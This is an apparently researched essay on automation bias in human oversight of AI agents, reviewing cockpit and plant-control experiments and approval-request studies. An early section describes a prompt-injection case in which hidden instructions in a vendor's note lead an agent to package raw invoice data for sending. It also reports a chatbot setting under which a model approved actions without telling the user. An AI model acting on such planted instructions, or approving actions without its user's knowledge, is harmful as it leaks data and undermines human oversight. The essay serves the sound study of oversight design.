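# Automation bias and whether displayed warnings change decisions on approval requests

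## Approval requests, warnings and how a changed decision is measured

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing other information. Most of what researchers know about it comes from cockpits, air traffic control and industrial control rooms, where a person supervises a machine that is usually right. A similar arrangement now exists on ordinary computers, where an AI agent (a language model that can operate tools such as email or a file system) proposes an action and a person allows or refuses it. The screen may also show a fact, not supplied by the agent, that bears on whether the action is right. Researchers in several fields have studied, under different names, whether such a fact changes the person's decision.

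*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on approval requests and includes the following case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. An attacker has hidden instructions in one of the documents, a vendor's note, and after reading it the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent has permission to send email, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains raw data. The request is displayed with an additional line explaining that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, which the user had said must not be sent out.

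The agent's question is an approval request, a prompt that holds a proposed action until a person, the reviewer, allows or refuses it. Anything the screen shows besides the proposed action is an annotation. The statement that the file came from raw invoice rows is a type of annotation called an independent fact, a checkable statement from a source other than the system that proposes the action. Here the source is a separate recorder that logs what the agent reads and writes.

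Approval requests are already routine. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four of them asked the user to make frequent decisions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and they could find no way to grant it in advance. Under the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, a language model sometimes approved an action without telling the user.

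### Facts, verdicts, reminders and explanations

Other annotations could replace the line about the invoice rows. A verdict ("unsafe") requires the reviewer to trust whoever reached it. A general reminder ("check this before you approve") contains nothing specific to report.csv. The agent's own explanation ("I prepared the report for the auditor") may be long and correct, but it comes from the system whose action is in doubt, and hidden instructions that steered the action may have steered the explanation too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Beyond Accuracy* that the step-by-step account an agent attaches to its work is a claim that checking took place, and need not match what the model did.

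An independent fact, such as where the file came from, leaves more of the work to the reviewer, who has to compare it with the instruction about summary totals. Hossain and colleagues deliberately designed their interface to quote the user's restriction and describe what would be sent, without labelling it a violation. The line between facts and verdicts is not sharp, though. Changing "built from raw invoice rows" to "built from restricted data" adds a judgement about which data the restriction covers.

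A statement from an independent source can still be false. A recorder that fails to track one copying step will display a wrong line that looks exactly like a correct one. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but incorrect summary could itself produce automation bias.

### Too much weight and too little

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the errors that result from automation bias into two types. In a commission error, a person follows an automated recommendation that other available evidence contradicts. A reviewer makes this error by approving a request because the agent proposed it, even though the line about the invoice rows is in view. Kahn and colleagues use the term more loosely, for following any incorrect direction from the automation. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report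 it. A reviewer would make this error if the recorder failed, no line appeared, and the reviewer took the missing line to mean there was no problem.

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond more slowly or less often to alarms after exposure to many, most of them false or unimportant. It can arise through habituation, in which a response weakens because the stimulus repeats, whether or not it is accurate. A reviewer who has seen a line about file origins on two hundred requests may stop reading it even if it was true every time. In the cry-wolf effect, by contrast, people respond more weakly because earlier warnings proved false. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes the effect as reacting more slowly to alerts and, in extreme cases, ignoring them altogether. The share of warnings that are correct is their positive predictive value,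 which can be low even for a good detector if real problems are rare.

People also respond to the absence of a warning. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting as a warning directs, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when no warning appears. A reviewer shows compliance by refusing the invoice file because of its warning line, and reliance by approving the next file because it has none.

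People showing automation bias give a machine's cue too much weight, while those with alarm fatigue give it too little. An approval screen with an annotation shows two cues, the agent's proposal and the recorder's line, so a reviewer can wrongly approve a request by overweighting the proposal, underweighting the line, or both. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, seems to have made both errors, trusting the machine's steering and disregarding its warnings. According to Kahn and colleagues, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Remedies are difficult because adding warnings to counter trust in the agent also adds to alarm fatigue, and training reviewers to defer to the recorder makes them less likely to catch its mistakes.

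Whether a person gives a cue too much weight depends on how good the cue is. In *Beyond AI advice*, a model of advice-taking published in 2026, it is best to lean neither way when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. A general tendency to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate, but can do harm when the person is the better judge.

### Two approval rates

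One way to test the line about the invoice rows is to measure the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of the requests reviewers should refuse that they approve. Hossain and colleagues pair it with the legitimate approval rate, the share of acceptable requests that reviewers approve. Both are needed because a display that frightened reviewers into refusing everything would bring the unsafe approval rate to zero, but the auditor would never receive any totals.

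An accurate annotation can easily lead reviewers to refuse legitimate requests. When the agent writes a file, the tracker behind Hossain and colleagues' interface keeps the ancestry of whatever the agent read, whether or not the agent copied it. Summary totals also come from raw invoice rows, so a true statement about raw rows could appear beside an acceptable file of totals, and some reviewers would refuse that file.

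Reporting only the useful work an agent completes misleads in the other direction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared user-written policies with a human-in-the-loop condition. In its first randomized sample of 94 participants, the completion rate for required actions was 3.8 percentage points higher with the policies, though the lower end of the interval was zero. The policies also blocked 25 percentage points less of the agents' overreach. A reader who saw only the completion figure would think the policies were a slight improvement.

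The table below uses invented counts. Reviewers answer 100 unsafe and 100 legitimate requests under each of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No annotation | 50 | 90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Same red banner on every request | 20 | 67 | 1.28 | −0.20 |
| Independent fact about each file | 20 | 90 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
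| Banner so severe that reviewers refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.58 |

The red banner and the independent fact have the same unsafe approval rate, 20%, but the banner also leads to 23 additional refusals of legitimate requests, and the fact does not. This difference matters more when unsafe requests are rare. Among 10,000 requests of which 100 are unsafe, the banner would stop 30 more unsafe actions than a bare prompt and block 2,277 more legitimate ones.

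### Sensitivity and bias

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. Sensitivity is the ability to tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Bias is a tendency to refuse or approve regardless of the request. In this theory, each request gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is, and the reviewer refuses when that impression passes a cut-off. The impressions vary around one average for legitimate requests and a higher average for unsafe ones. Sensitivity is measured as the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and bias as the position of the cut-off relative to their midpoint.

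Let H be the share of unsafe requests that reviewers refuse and F the share of legitimate requests that they refuse. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is 0.84 and Z(0.1) is −1.28. With no annotation H is 0.5 and F is 0.1, which gives a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0.64. With the red banner H rises to 0.8, but F rises to 0.33, and d′ stays at 1.28. The reviewers have become no better at telling the requests apart; they refuse more of both. Only c has moved, and a negative c here means a leaning towards refusal. (The sign depends on which answer counts as a "yes": in *Beyond AI advice* a negative c means a leaning towards accepting.)

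With the independent fact, d′ rises to 2.12. The value of c also falls, even though reviewers refuse no more legitimate requests than before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two kinds of request, which shifts when they move apart. Reading c together with the two rates is therefore safer than reading it alone. Z has no finite value in the last row, so the table uses the usual correction of adding half a response to each count.

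The same banner on every request gives no information about which requests are bad. It could still raise sensitivity by making reviewers check more carefully, but only the counts can show whether it does.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to the supervision of AI. Benk and Miller's experiment is a good example of what this approach can reveal. They asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with some receiving simulated AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But participants who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than those without assistance. Their response criterion (c) was lower by 0.19, and by 0.34 when an explanation came with the recommendation.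 Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this difference. Benk and Miller also say that experts are as susceptible as novices, because prior knowledge improved sensitivity but did not change c. This is weak evidence about professionals, since the participants were lay people solving word puzzles.

Refusing more often can also make decisions worse. Chen and colleagues had five language models review restaurant recommendations and always showed them the evidence of any error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors, with or without an account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation. As that account grew more elaborate, the rate at which one model rejected correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The result illustrates the measure but is only weak evidence about people, since the reviewers were language models.

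An experiment also needs a baseline to show that an annotation changed a decision, because the reviewer who refuses the invoice file might have refused it anyway. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler included a baseline in their measures in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue beforehand in some blocks and no cue in others. Compliance was c without cues minus c after a red cue, so zero meant the warning had made no difference. Reliance was c after a green cue minus c without cues.

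The students complied with the cues, but too little. In the final block, their sensitivity was 1.46 in the groups with the weaker cues and 2.39 in the groups with the better ones. Always following the cue would have given 1.93 and 3.03. Using their own judgement made the results worse here, even though the students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

### From display to decision

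Before the line about the invoice rows can change the outcome, several things have to happen in the reviewer's head and hands.

1. The reviewer sees the line. Someone who looks from the file name straight to the approve button does not.
2. The reviewer understands it, and knows that "raw invoice rows" means the individual entries.
3. The reviewer believes it. Past errors by the recorder, or great trust in the agent, can stand in the way.
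4. The reviewer judges it relevant. This takes a connection to the instruction about summary totals, perhaps given an hour earlier. It is possible to accept that the file came from raw rows and to suppose that the agent added them up first.
5. The reviewer acts on it and refuses. Under a deadline, someone may approve with misgivings.

Losses at these steps compound. If 90% of the reviewers who passed one step also passed the next, starting with 90% at the first, only 59% would reach the end. The steps also need not happen in a strict order. Research on emergency warnings likewise treats people's response as a process, and Mileti and Peek (2000) describe people as repeatedly processing their perceptions until these fit a picture of what is going on. A reviewer who doubts the line may believe it only after rereading it and opening the file.

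The two approval rates measure only reviewers' final decisions. If the warning line changes neither rate, reviewers may have overlooked it, or they may have read it and disbelieved it. A brighter colour would help only if they overlooked it. Distinguishing these cases requires separate measurements, such as recordings of where reviewers look or questions about what they understood.

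## When the contradicting evidence is on another instrument

A warning on an approval screen appears next to the request it concerns. In a cockpit, the reading that would show that an automated message is wrong is often on a different instrument, and the pilot has to look for it. Experiments since the early 1990s have found that people often follow an automated cue even when a correct instrument in view contradicts it. Both airline pilots and students have done this, and experimenters had told the students that the automation made mistakes and the instruments did not.

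### A false engine fire

In an experiment published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today, a trade publication that interviewed Skitka. An alerting system called EICAS shows the crew messages about faults. While preparing for the flight, the pilots were reminded that an engine fire would also show on five other indicators. During the flight, EICAS displayed a warning of an engine fire that did not exist.

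Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire after the flight, they said that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer not to shut the engine down. They therefore knew the rule that would have prevented the error. Their answers also weaken the argument that the shutdown was cautious because an engine fire is worse than the loss of one engine's thrust.

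Some pilots also misremembered the evidence. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes pilots who justified the shutdown by recalling several indicators that confirmed the fire, although none of them had been present. She calls this phantom memory and attributes it to a tendency to see what one expects to see, which experience can make worse. The pilots may instead have filled in the missing indicators afterwards, when they had to explain a drastic action. We can't tell which happened from recollections after the flight. Either way, asking reviewers what they saw on an approval screen is a poor way to find out what was on it, because someone who has approved a request has a reason to remember facts that supported the approval.

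Every pilot flew with the alerting system, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from automation. Perhaps almost as many would have shut the engine down if a colleague had warned them of a fire instead.

### Paper and electronic checklists

An earlier experiment did vary how much was automated. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) started from accidents in which investigators had cited improper checklist use. One remedy is an electronic checklist that keeps track of skipped items, but the researchers warned that it might create new problems while solving old ones. They tested this in a simulation in which crews had to decide whether to shut down an engine. The most automated checklist sensed the state of the aircraft and recommended shutting down an engine that seemed to be on fire, but the ordinary engine readings showed that this engine was recovering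 and that the other was more badly damaged.

Aviation Today reports that 25% of the crews with a traditional paper checklist shut the engine down, compared with 75% of those with the self-sensing version. Both groups could see the same engine readings. A likely reason is that crews using the paper checklist had to check the instruments themselves. The self-sensing checklist did that step for the crew, so they missed the point at which they would have noticed the conflict. An AI agent that reports having already checked the recipient of an email may have the same effect on a reviewer.

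### Eighty students and a monitoring aid

The first direct comparison of people working with and without an automated aid on the same events came from students. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the experiment, which she, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates "flew" on a personal computer whose screen had four parts:

- a tracking task, which needed the most constant attention, in which students used a joystick to keep their own symbol on a moving target;
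- a map, on which their aircraft passed red and blue waypoints, each requiring the press of a matching button;
- a set of gauges, which required a button press when a pointer entered a red zone, or a different one when three did so together;
- a message area, where half the students received prompts from an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response.

Eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds contained 100 events in total: 22 waypoints, 22 triple-gauge events and 56 single-gauge events. A gauge that nobody responded to returned to a safe value after 10 seconds. The aid gave the right prompt for 88 events. It gave no prompt for six, which were the opportunities for omission errors. For the other six, it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it might miss events or give faulty information,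 and that all the other instruments were 100% accurate. All of these students later recalled that the other instruments were accurate.

On the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average. Students without it missed 0.18. As error rates these are 41% and 3%. (The report also puts the accuracy of the aided group on these events at 65%, which does not match its own mean, since missing 2.44 of 6 leaves 59%. The figure may have strayed in from the false directives, where the error rate was 65%.)

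The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives. One student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Skitka had no comparison group for this result, because a person without an aid can't follow its directives.

Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, and those without it to 83.68. The table breaks down both totals. Skitka does not report how the unaided group did on the six events with false directives, but subtracting the group's other scores from its total leaves a perfect score on those six, as one would expect of students who saw no directives.

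| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aid gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gave a false directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid helped the students slightly on each of the many events where it worked, but hurt them much more on each of the few where it failed. At these rates, it would have stopped being worth having if it had failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%. People would probably rely less on a worse aid, though, so the real break-even point could be different. The break-even calculation also treats all events as equally important, but in a cockpit, or when an agent asks to send out confidential data, one bad event can outweigh many good ones.

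The scoring also differed slightly between the two kinds of event. Any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button, while the 88 ordinary events required the correct response. This may explain why the unaided students scored 97% on the unannounced events but only 82% on the ordinary ones. It also suggests that the aid helped partly by telling students which button to press.

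A student who followed every prompt without looking at the gauges would have scored 88. The aided group had perfect instruments to check but scored only 88.67, a gain of less than one event in a hundred. The students caught some of the aid's errors, but they lost nearly as many points by responding wrongly, or not at all, when the aid was right. A student who followed the aid only when the instruments agreed, and watched the instruments for events the aid missed, could have scored 100.

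The students underestimated the aid's reliability and still followed most of its false directives. On average they thought it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. These estimates don't support the simple explanation that the students trusted the aid too much.

Differences between students are more informative. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid made their responses more accurate followed more false directives (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who agreed more strongly that it let them off-load responsibility (0.66). The correlations with missed events were weaker, at 0.44 for each. Students who estimated that the aid gave more inappropriate directives made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka reverses this last result in her text, writing that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors,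 but the figures in her report have the opposite sign. These correlations don't establish causation, because the students filled in the questionnaire at the end, and a student who had caught the aid making mistakes would naturally have rated it lower.

Skitka repeated the basic result with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false directives. A second crew member made no difference, nor did the word "Verify" beside each directive, but training about these errors reduced the number of false directives they followed. The same laboratory ran this replication with the same task, and Mosier also co-wrote the checklist and engine-fire studies, so the classic results are not fully independent of one another.

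Other studies support the general idea but not a universal rule. Benk and Miller's recent word-puzzle study, described earlier, indicates that people accept an answer on less evidence when a machine recommends it. The students in Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's study gave their cues too little weight, but they had only blurred images to compare them with. Skitka's students had perfectly accurate instruments, so following the aid when it contradicted them could only make their decisions worse.

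### Where attention goes

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain these errors mainly by how people divide their attention. They connect automation bias with complacency, which in this literature means checking an automated system less often than one should. Roughly, they argue that a person with too many tasks to attend to at once looks less often at the raw readings behind an automated aid that is usually right, and more often at the tasks that have no aid. Usually nothing bad happens, so the person checks even less. When the aid fails, the reading that would reveal the failure is on an instrument the person has stopped looking at.

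Complacency depends on workload, which is central evidence for this account. People detect most of the automation's failures when monitoring it is their only task, but they miss many more when they also have manual tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it.

Skitka's experiment had the features this account requires. Students had a continuous tracking task, and the aid's directives were right 94% of the time, so a student who checked every directive against the instruments would have found a fault about once in sixteen checks. The explanation is fairly convincing for the unannounced events, because students without the aid, who had to keep scanning the gauges, missed almost nothing.

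In the same experiment, the aided students did not track significantly better than the unaided group, and they rated the work as equally difficult and effortful. These results fit less well with the idea that they moved their attention from the gauges to the tracking task. They may have used the saved attention for something Skitka did not measure, or the tracking scores may have varied too much to show an improvement. They may also have stopped watching the gauges because they felt that the gauges were the aid's responsibility. Aviation Today lists this among Skitka's explanations, along with a preference for mental short cuts, the habit of working less hard in a group (with the computer as a member of the group), and deference to the computer as an authority. It also suggests self-doubt, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has fallen behind rather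 than that the machine is wrong.

False directives are harder to explain by attention alone. The student knows from the directive which gauge to check, and a glance at it would have been enough to expose the error. Some students presumably pressed the button without looking. But Parasuraman and Manzey also describe experiments in which people called up all the readings they needed to expose a wrong diagnosis and followed it anyway. They interpret this as looking at the readings without taking them in. People could also have taken in the readings and decided that the machine was more likely to be right.

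This limits what eye-tracking can show about approval requests. A reviewer whose eyes rest for a second on the line about the invoice rows may have understood it, disbelieved it or not registered it. The engine-fire and monitoring-aid experiments do not separate these possibilities, because both counted actions and neither required participants to have the contradicting reading in front of them before deciding. Skitka later used written scenarios that presented both kinds of information at once.

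Whether it is a mistake to stop checking an aid depends on how much checking interferes with other tasks. If the aid is right fifteen times in sixteen, it is sensible to check somewhat less. Skitka set a stricter standard, arguing that because the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, the rational response to any conflict was to follow the gauges. This is clearly right for a student who has seen the conflict, but a student who hasn't must decide how often to look, and the experiment did not measure how much an extra look would have interfered with other tasks.

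### Checking one display against another

According to Mosier, early pilots judged height, distance and weather from imperfect cues outside the window, and experienced ones could do this quickly by recognising familiar patterns. In a glass cockpit, she says, each reading is usually accurate for what it represents, and most errors come from failing to notice that one reading is inconsistent with the rest. To establish this consistency, which Mosier calls coherence, pilots have to deliberately compare, step by step, what each display shows with what it should show in the current mode of flight. She argues that designers have made this harder by favouring pictures that encourage a quick impression and by hiding the data pilots would need to retrace what the system did.

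Her example of how badly this can go is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. The pilots seem to have wanted the aircraft to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They entered the number for that angle while the system was in a mode that treated it as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into mountainous terrain several miles short of the airport. The settings for the two kinds of descent looked very similar. The pilots had entered the number they intended, and it was wrong only for that mode. A file name on an approval request can mislead in the same way, since "report.csv" looks normal until someone compares it with a record of where the contents came from.

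Mosier and four colleagues found in 2007 that when information conflicted, pilots generally took longer to make a diagnosis and checked and double-checked more information. But pilots under time pressure searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses, and these effects were worse when indicators conflicted. The 1998 result, in which nearly everyone acted on one false message, is therefore better read as an example of what can happen with an urgent alarm than as a rate for every automated cue. An approval request that waits for an answer allows more time than an engine fire, although a reviewer with a long queue may still feel rushed.

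### What accountability changes

People who expect to justify their decisions to others often reason more carefully, and Mosier and Skitka tested whether this would also reduce automation bias. In the engine-fire experiment, the researchers varied the accountability demands on the pilots, but this had no significant effect on performance. In a later analysis, pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation checked more often that it was functioning correctly and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had summarised parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots and reported the same association in both groups.

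The association is weak evidence that accountability causes checking. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. Pilots who checked a lot during the flight may also have described themselves as accountable because they had done so. The researchers found the difference by sorting pilots after the fact, so confirming it required a new experiment.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported an experiment with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Making students accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, reduced both omission and commission errors. Because the researchers imposed the accountability, the result is better evidence of cause than a study that only asked about it. They traced the omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and the commission errors to a failure to take other information into account and a belief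 that the aid's judgement was superior.

The students' result is compatible with the null result with pilots. An experimenter's instruction may add little to the responsibility an airline pilot already feels, whereas students working for course credit have more room to become careful. If so, an organisation that tells professional reviewers they are accountable for their approvals might see little change. What people are accountable for probably also matters. The students improved when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, which gives no reason to expect the same improvement from reviewers who are accountable for how quickly they clear a queue.

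## When the contradicting evidence is beside the recommendation

Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges on the same screen as the monitoring aid, and they still followed most of its false directives. Either they never looked at the gauge that contradicted the directive, or they looked and gave it too little weight. If reviewers likewise approve bad requests because they don't look for contrary evidence, an annotation that puts the evidence next to the proposed action should help. If they see the evidence but dismiss it because a machine recommended otherwise, the annotation will change little.

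Skitka distinguishes failing to look at contrary evidence, which she calls a "short-circuited analysis," from seeing it and discounting it. To tell the two apart, she had to make sure nobody could overlook the evidence. A flight simulation can't guarantee that, so she used written scenarios.

### Which engine to shut down

Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. In the scenario, they hear a bang, the aircraft becomes hard to handle and they smell smoke. The flight computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Before going on, each student had to correctly state which engine had the problem according to the computer's message and which did according to the gauges. Skitka took the problem from the checklist experiment by Mosier, Palmer and Degani.

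Each student then made 18 choices between the two engines. Before each choice, the students learned how often the computer was right, how often the gauges were right, and whether the nearest airport was close or far. Each source had three levels of reliability: 50%, 80% and a top level that Skitka gives as 90% in some places and 99% in others. A choice that agreed with the computer scored +1, and one that agreed with the gauges scored −1. Each combination of reliabilities also appeared with the two sources swapped, so students who judged both sources by the same standard would average zero, and those who discounted the gauges would average more than zero.

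The average was 0.01, meaning the students sided with the computer in 50.5% of their choices. With 70 students, the margin of error runs from about 46% to 55%, so a large general preference for the computer is unlikely. The students followed each source, computer or gauges, more often when it was the more reliable one. The distance to the airport made no difference.

An average of zero can hide two groups with opposite preferences, and Skitka did find two peaks, at −0.33 and +0.33. She took them as a sign that some people systematically prefer automated information and others prefer gauges. A less worrying explanation is that most students differed only in the six of the 18 choices where the two sources were equally reliable, so neither answer was better. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and sided with the computer when the two were equal, would average exactly +0.33,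 or −0.33 if they sided with the gauges instead. The peaks fit this explanation, but Skitka doesn't report individual choices, so other patterns could have produced the same averages.

### Acting and doing nothing

In the engine scenario, both sources recommended action. In the flight task, the aid usually told students to press a button, while the normal gauges implied that they should do nothing. Students might have followed false directives because they preferred acting to waiting, whatever the source of the advice. Skitka wrote two more scenarios to test this.

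In one, 69 other students imagined driving home late at night in a car with an on-board computer. For half of them, the computer warned them to stop because the oil pressure had failed, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the fault and the computer reported no problem. In the other scenario, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor. One source indicated that the core was overheating, which called for an emergency shutdown, and the other indicated that there was no problem.

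| Scenario | Students | Mean preference (−1 gauges, +1 computer) | Spread between students (SD) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft engine | 70 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| Nuclear reactor | 61 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Again the students had no overall preference for the computer, but they tended to side with whichever source recommended acting. In the reactor scenario, they sided with the computer 68% of the time when it called for a shutdown (mean 0.36) and with the gauges 69% of the time when the gauges did (mean −0.38).

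The strength of this tendency depended on what could go wrong. In the car scenario, students leaned towards stopping in a safe neighbourhood, even when the less reliable source told them to stop. They did not lean that way in a dangerous neighbourhood. In the reactor scenario, they leaned towards a shutdown in all conditions, but much more strongly when a missed fault could release radioactivity.

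Skitka calls this an action bias and treats it as a departure from rationality, since the students sometimes followed the less reliable source. That seems too harsh. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong. If the two err independently and overheating was as likely as not to begin with, the chance that the core is overheating is

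(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31.

A supervisor who faces a 31% chance of a radioactive release has good reason to shut the reactor down, even though the more reliable source shows no fault. If only one such case in a hundred involved real overheating, the chance would fall below half a per cent and the right choice would be less obvious. Skitka didn't tell the students how often such cases involved real overheating, so nobody can say that a shutdown was the wrong choice.

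The car and reactor results don't transfer directly to approval requests. Shutting down a reactor is both the active choice and the cautious one, so the scenarios can't separate a preference for action from a wish to avoid disaster. When an agent asks to send a file, a preference for action would favor approving the request, while a wish to avoid disaster would favor refusing it.

### What the scenarios leave out

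Skitka concludes that automation changes which information people use, not how they interpret it, and her comparison of the two kinds of experiment supports this. In the written scenarios, students who had certainly read both sources followed the more reliable one. Students in the flight task usually followed the less reliable one when the two conflicted. The obvious difference is that they could act without having seen the conflict.

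There were other differences too. The students reading scenarios had no deadline and nothing else to do. They had not just watched the computer be right fifteen times in a row, so they could not have formed a habit of agreeing with it. They also saw each source's reliability as a percentage just before every choice, and could get most of the answers right by picking the larger number. A reviewer deciding whether to let an agent send report.csv has no such numbers. The scenarios are good evidence that students have no general belief that computers are more reliable than gauges, but weaker evidence about how a busy person weighs two conflicting displays during a shift.

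The scenarios also presented the information from both sources explicitly. Students read that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing, whereas a pilot has to work this out from temperatures, pressures and speeds. An annotation such as "built from raw invoice rows" falls in between, because the reviewer can read it at a glance but still has to connect it with the instruction about summary totals.

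Skitka also tested whether personality predicts who sides with the computer. Closed-minded students tended to do so in the aircraft scenario, those who disliked ambiguity in the car scenario, and those who liked order in the reactor scenario. Each correlation was about 0.26, and none appeared in more than one scenario. Each study used so many personality scales that one weak correlation per scenario could easily be chance, so choosing reviewers by personality on this evidence would be unwise.

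### Telling people to look

In Skitka's replication with 144 students, half the crews got a "Verify" prompt telling them to look. This would be a simple remedy if the problem is that people don't look, but it had no significant effect.

The word appeared beside both correct and false directives, like a red banner on every request, so it didn't help students tell which ones to check. The null result is imprecise, though, because each side of the comparison had only 48 crews (single students or pairs). The study could easily have missed a reduction of half an error out of six.

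Skitka also varied the training. One group learned that they could check directives against the gauges and the map, and followed an average of 3.84 of the six false directives. Another group learned that they must check, and followed 3.31. The last group also heard that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. They followed 2.59.

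Skitka reports that this last group did significantly better than both of the others. Her test statistic (an F of 12.80) is hard to reconcile with the averages and spreads she gives, which imply a value nearer 4. Based on those averages and spreads, the improvement over ordinary training still looks real, but the improvement over the "must verify" group could be due to chance. Even the best-trained students followed 43% of the false directives.

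None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. This is unsurprising for the "Verify" prompt, which appeared only with a directive, because omission errors occur when there is no directive. An approval screen has the same gap when a reminder appears only on requests that another system has already flagged.

A second person didn't help with either error. The co-pilots shared the monitoring, but they also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, which Skitka included to stand in for navigation and radio work. She had expected that a partner might either make people more attentive or let them relax. In one experiment she cites, people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Perhaps in Skitka's study the temptation to leave the monitoring to a partner cancelled out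 the benefit of having a second observer.

A parallel simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, which Mosier and colleagues published in 2001, used professional pilots in crews of two. According to Skitka, automation bias persisted there too. The simulation had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it shows that two pilots can make these errors together, but not whether they make fewer than one pilot would. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether requiring two people to approve an agent's request would reduce errors.

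### People who check and still follow wrong advice

Experiments with simulated industrial plants complicate the idea that people go wrong by not looking, though the scenarios and the "Verify" prompt both fit it. Participants keep a process running with the help of an aid that diagnoses faults and recommends repairs. They can call up the plant's own readings to test a diagnosis before acting on it, so the experimenters can see what each person checked. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two such experiments, which examined how an aid's effects depend on how much of the work it takes over and how long people have used it.

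Many participants in such simulations follow a wrong diagnosis after checking it only partly, as Skitka would predict. Others call up every reading they need to expose the error but still follow the diagnosis, as Parasuraman and Manzey describe.

These people may have looked at the readings without taking them in, or understood them but trusted the aid more. They may also have misinterpreted the readings, since inferring a leak or a blocked valve from several flows and pressures takes skill. A record of what people opened would look the same in all three cases.

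On an approval request, a plainly worded annotation should help a reviewer who can't interpret raw data. It may also help one who looks at the data without taking it in, if the wording is hard to mistake for agreement. It won't help someone who reads "built from raw invoice rows", understands it and decides that the agent must have had its reasons. The simulations don't show how common this last kind of reviewer is, but they do show that Skitka's sharp division between people who fail to look and people who discount what they see is too simple.

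People who experience one kind of failure in an aid check more carefully for that kind, but not for others. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a plant simulation. Some of them experienced the aid failing to announce faults during training, while the rest only heard that this might happen. Those who had experienced the missed faults monitored the plant more carefully for unannounced ones and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and followed wrong ones about as often.

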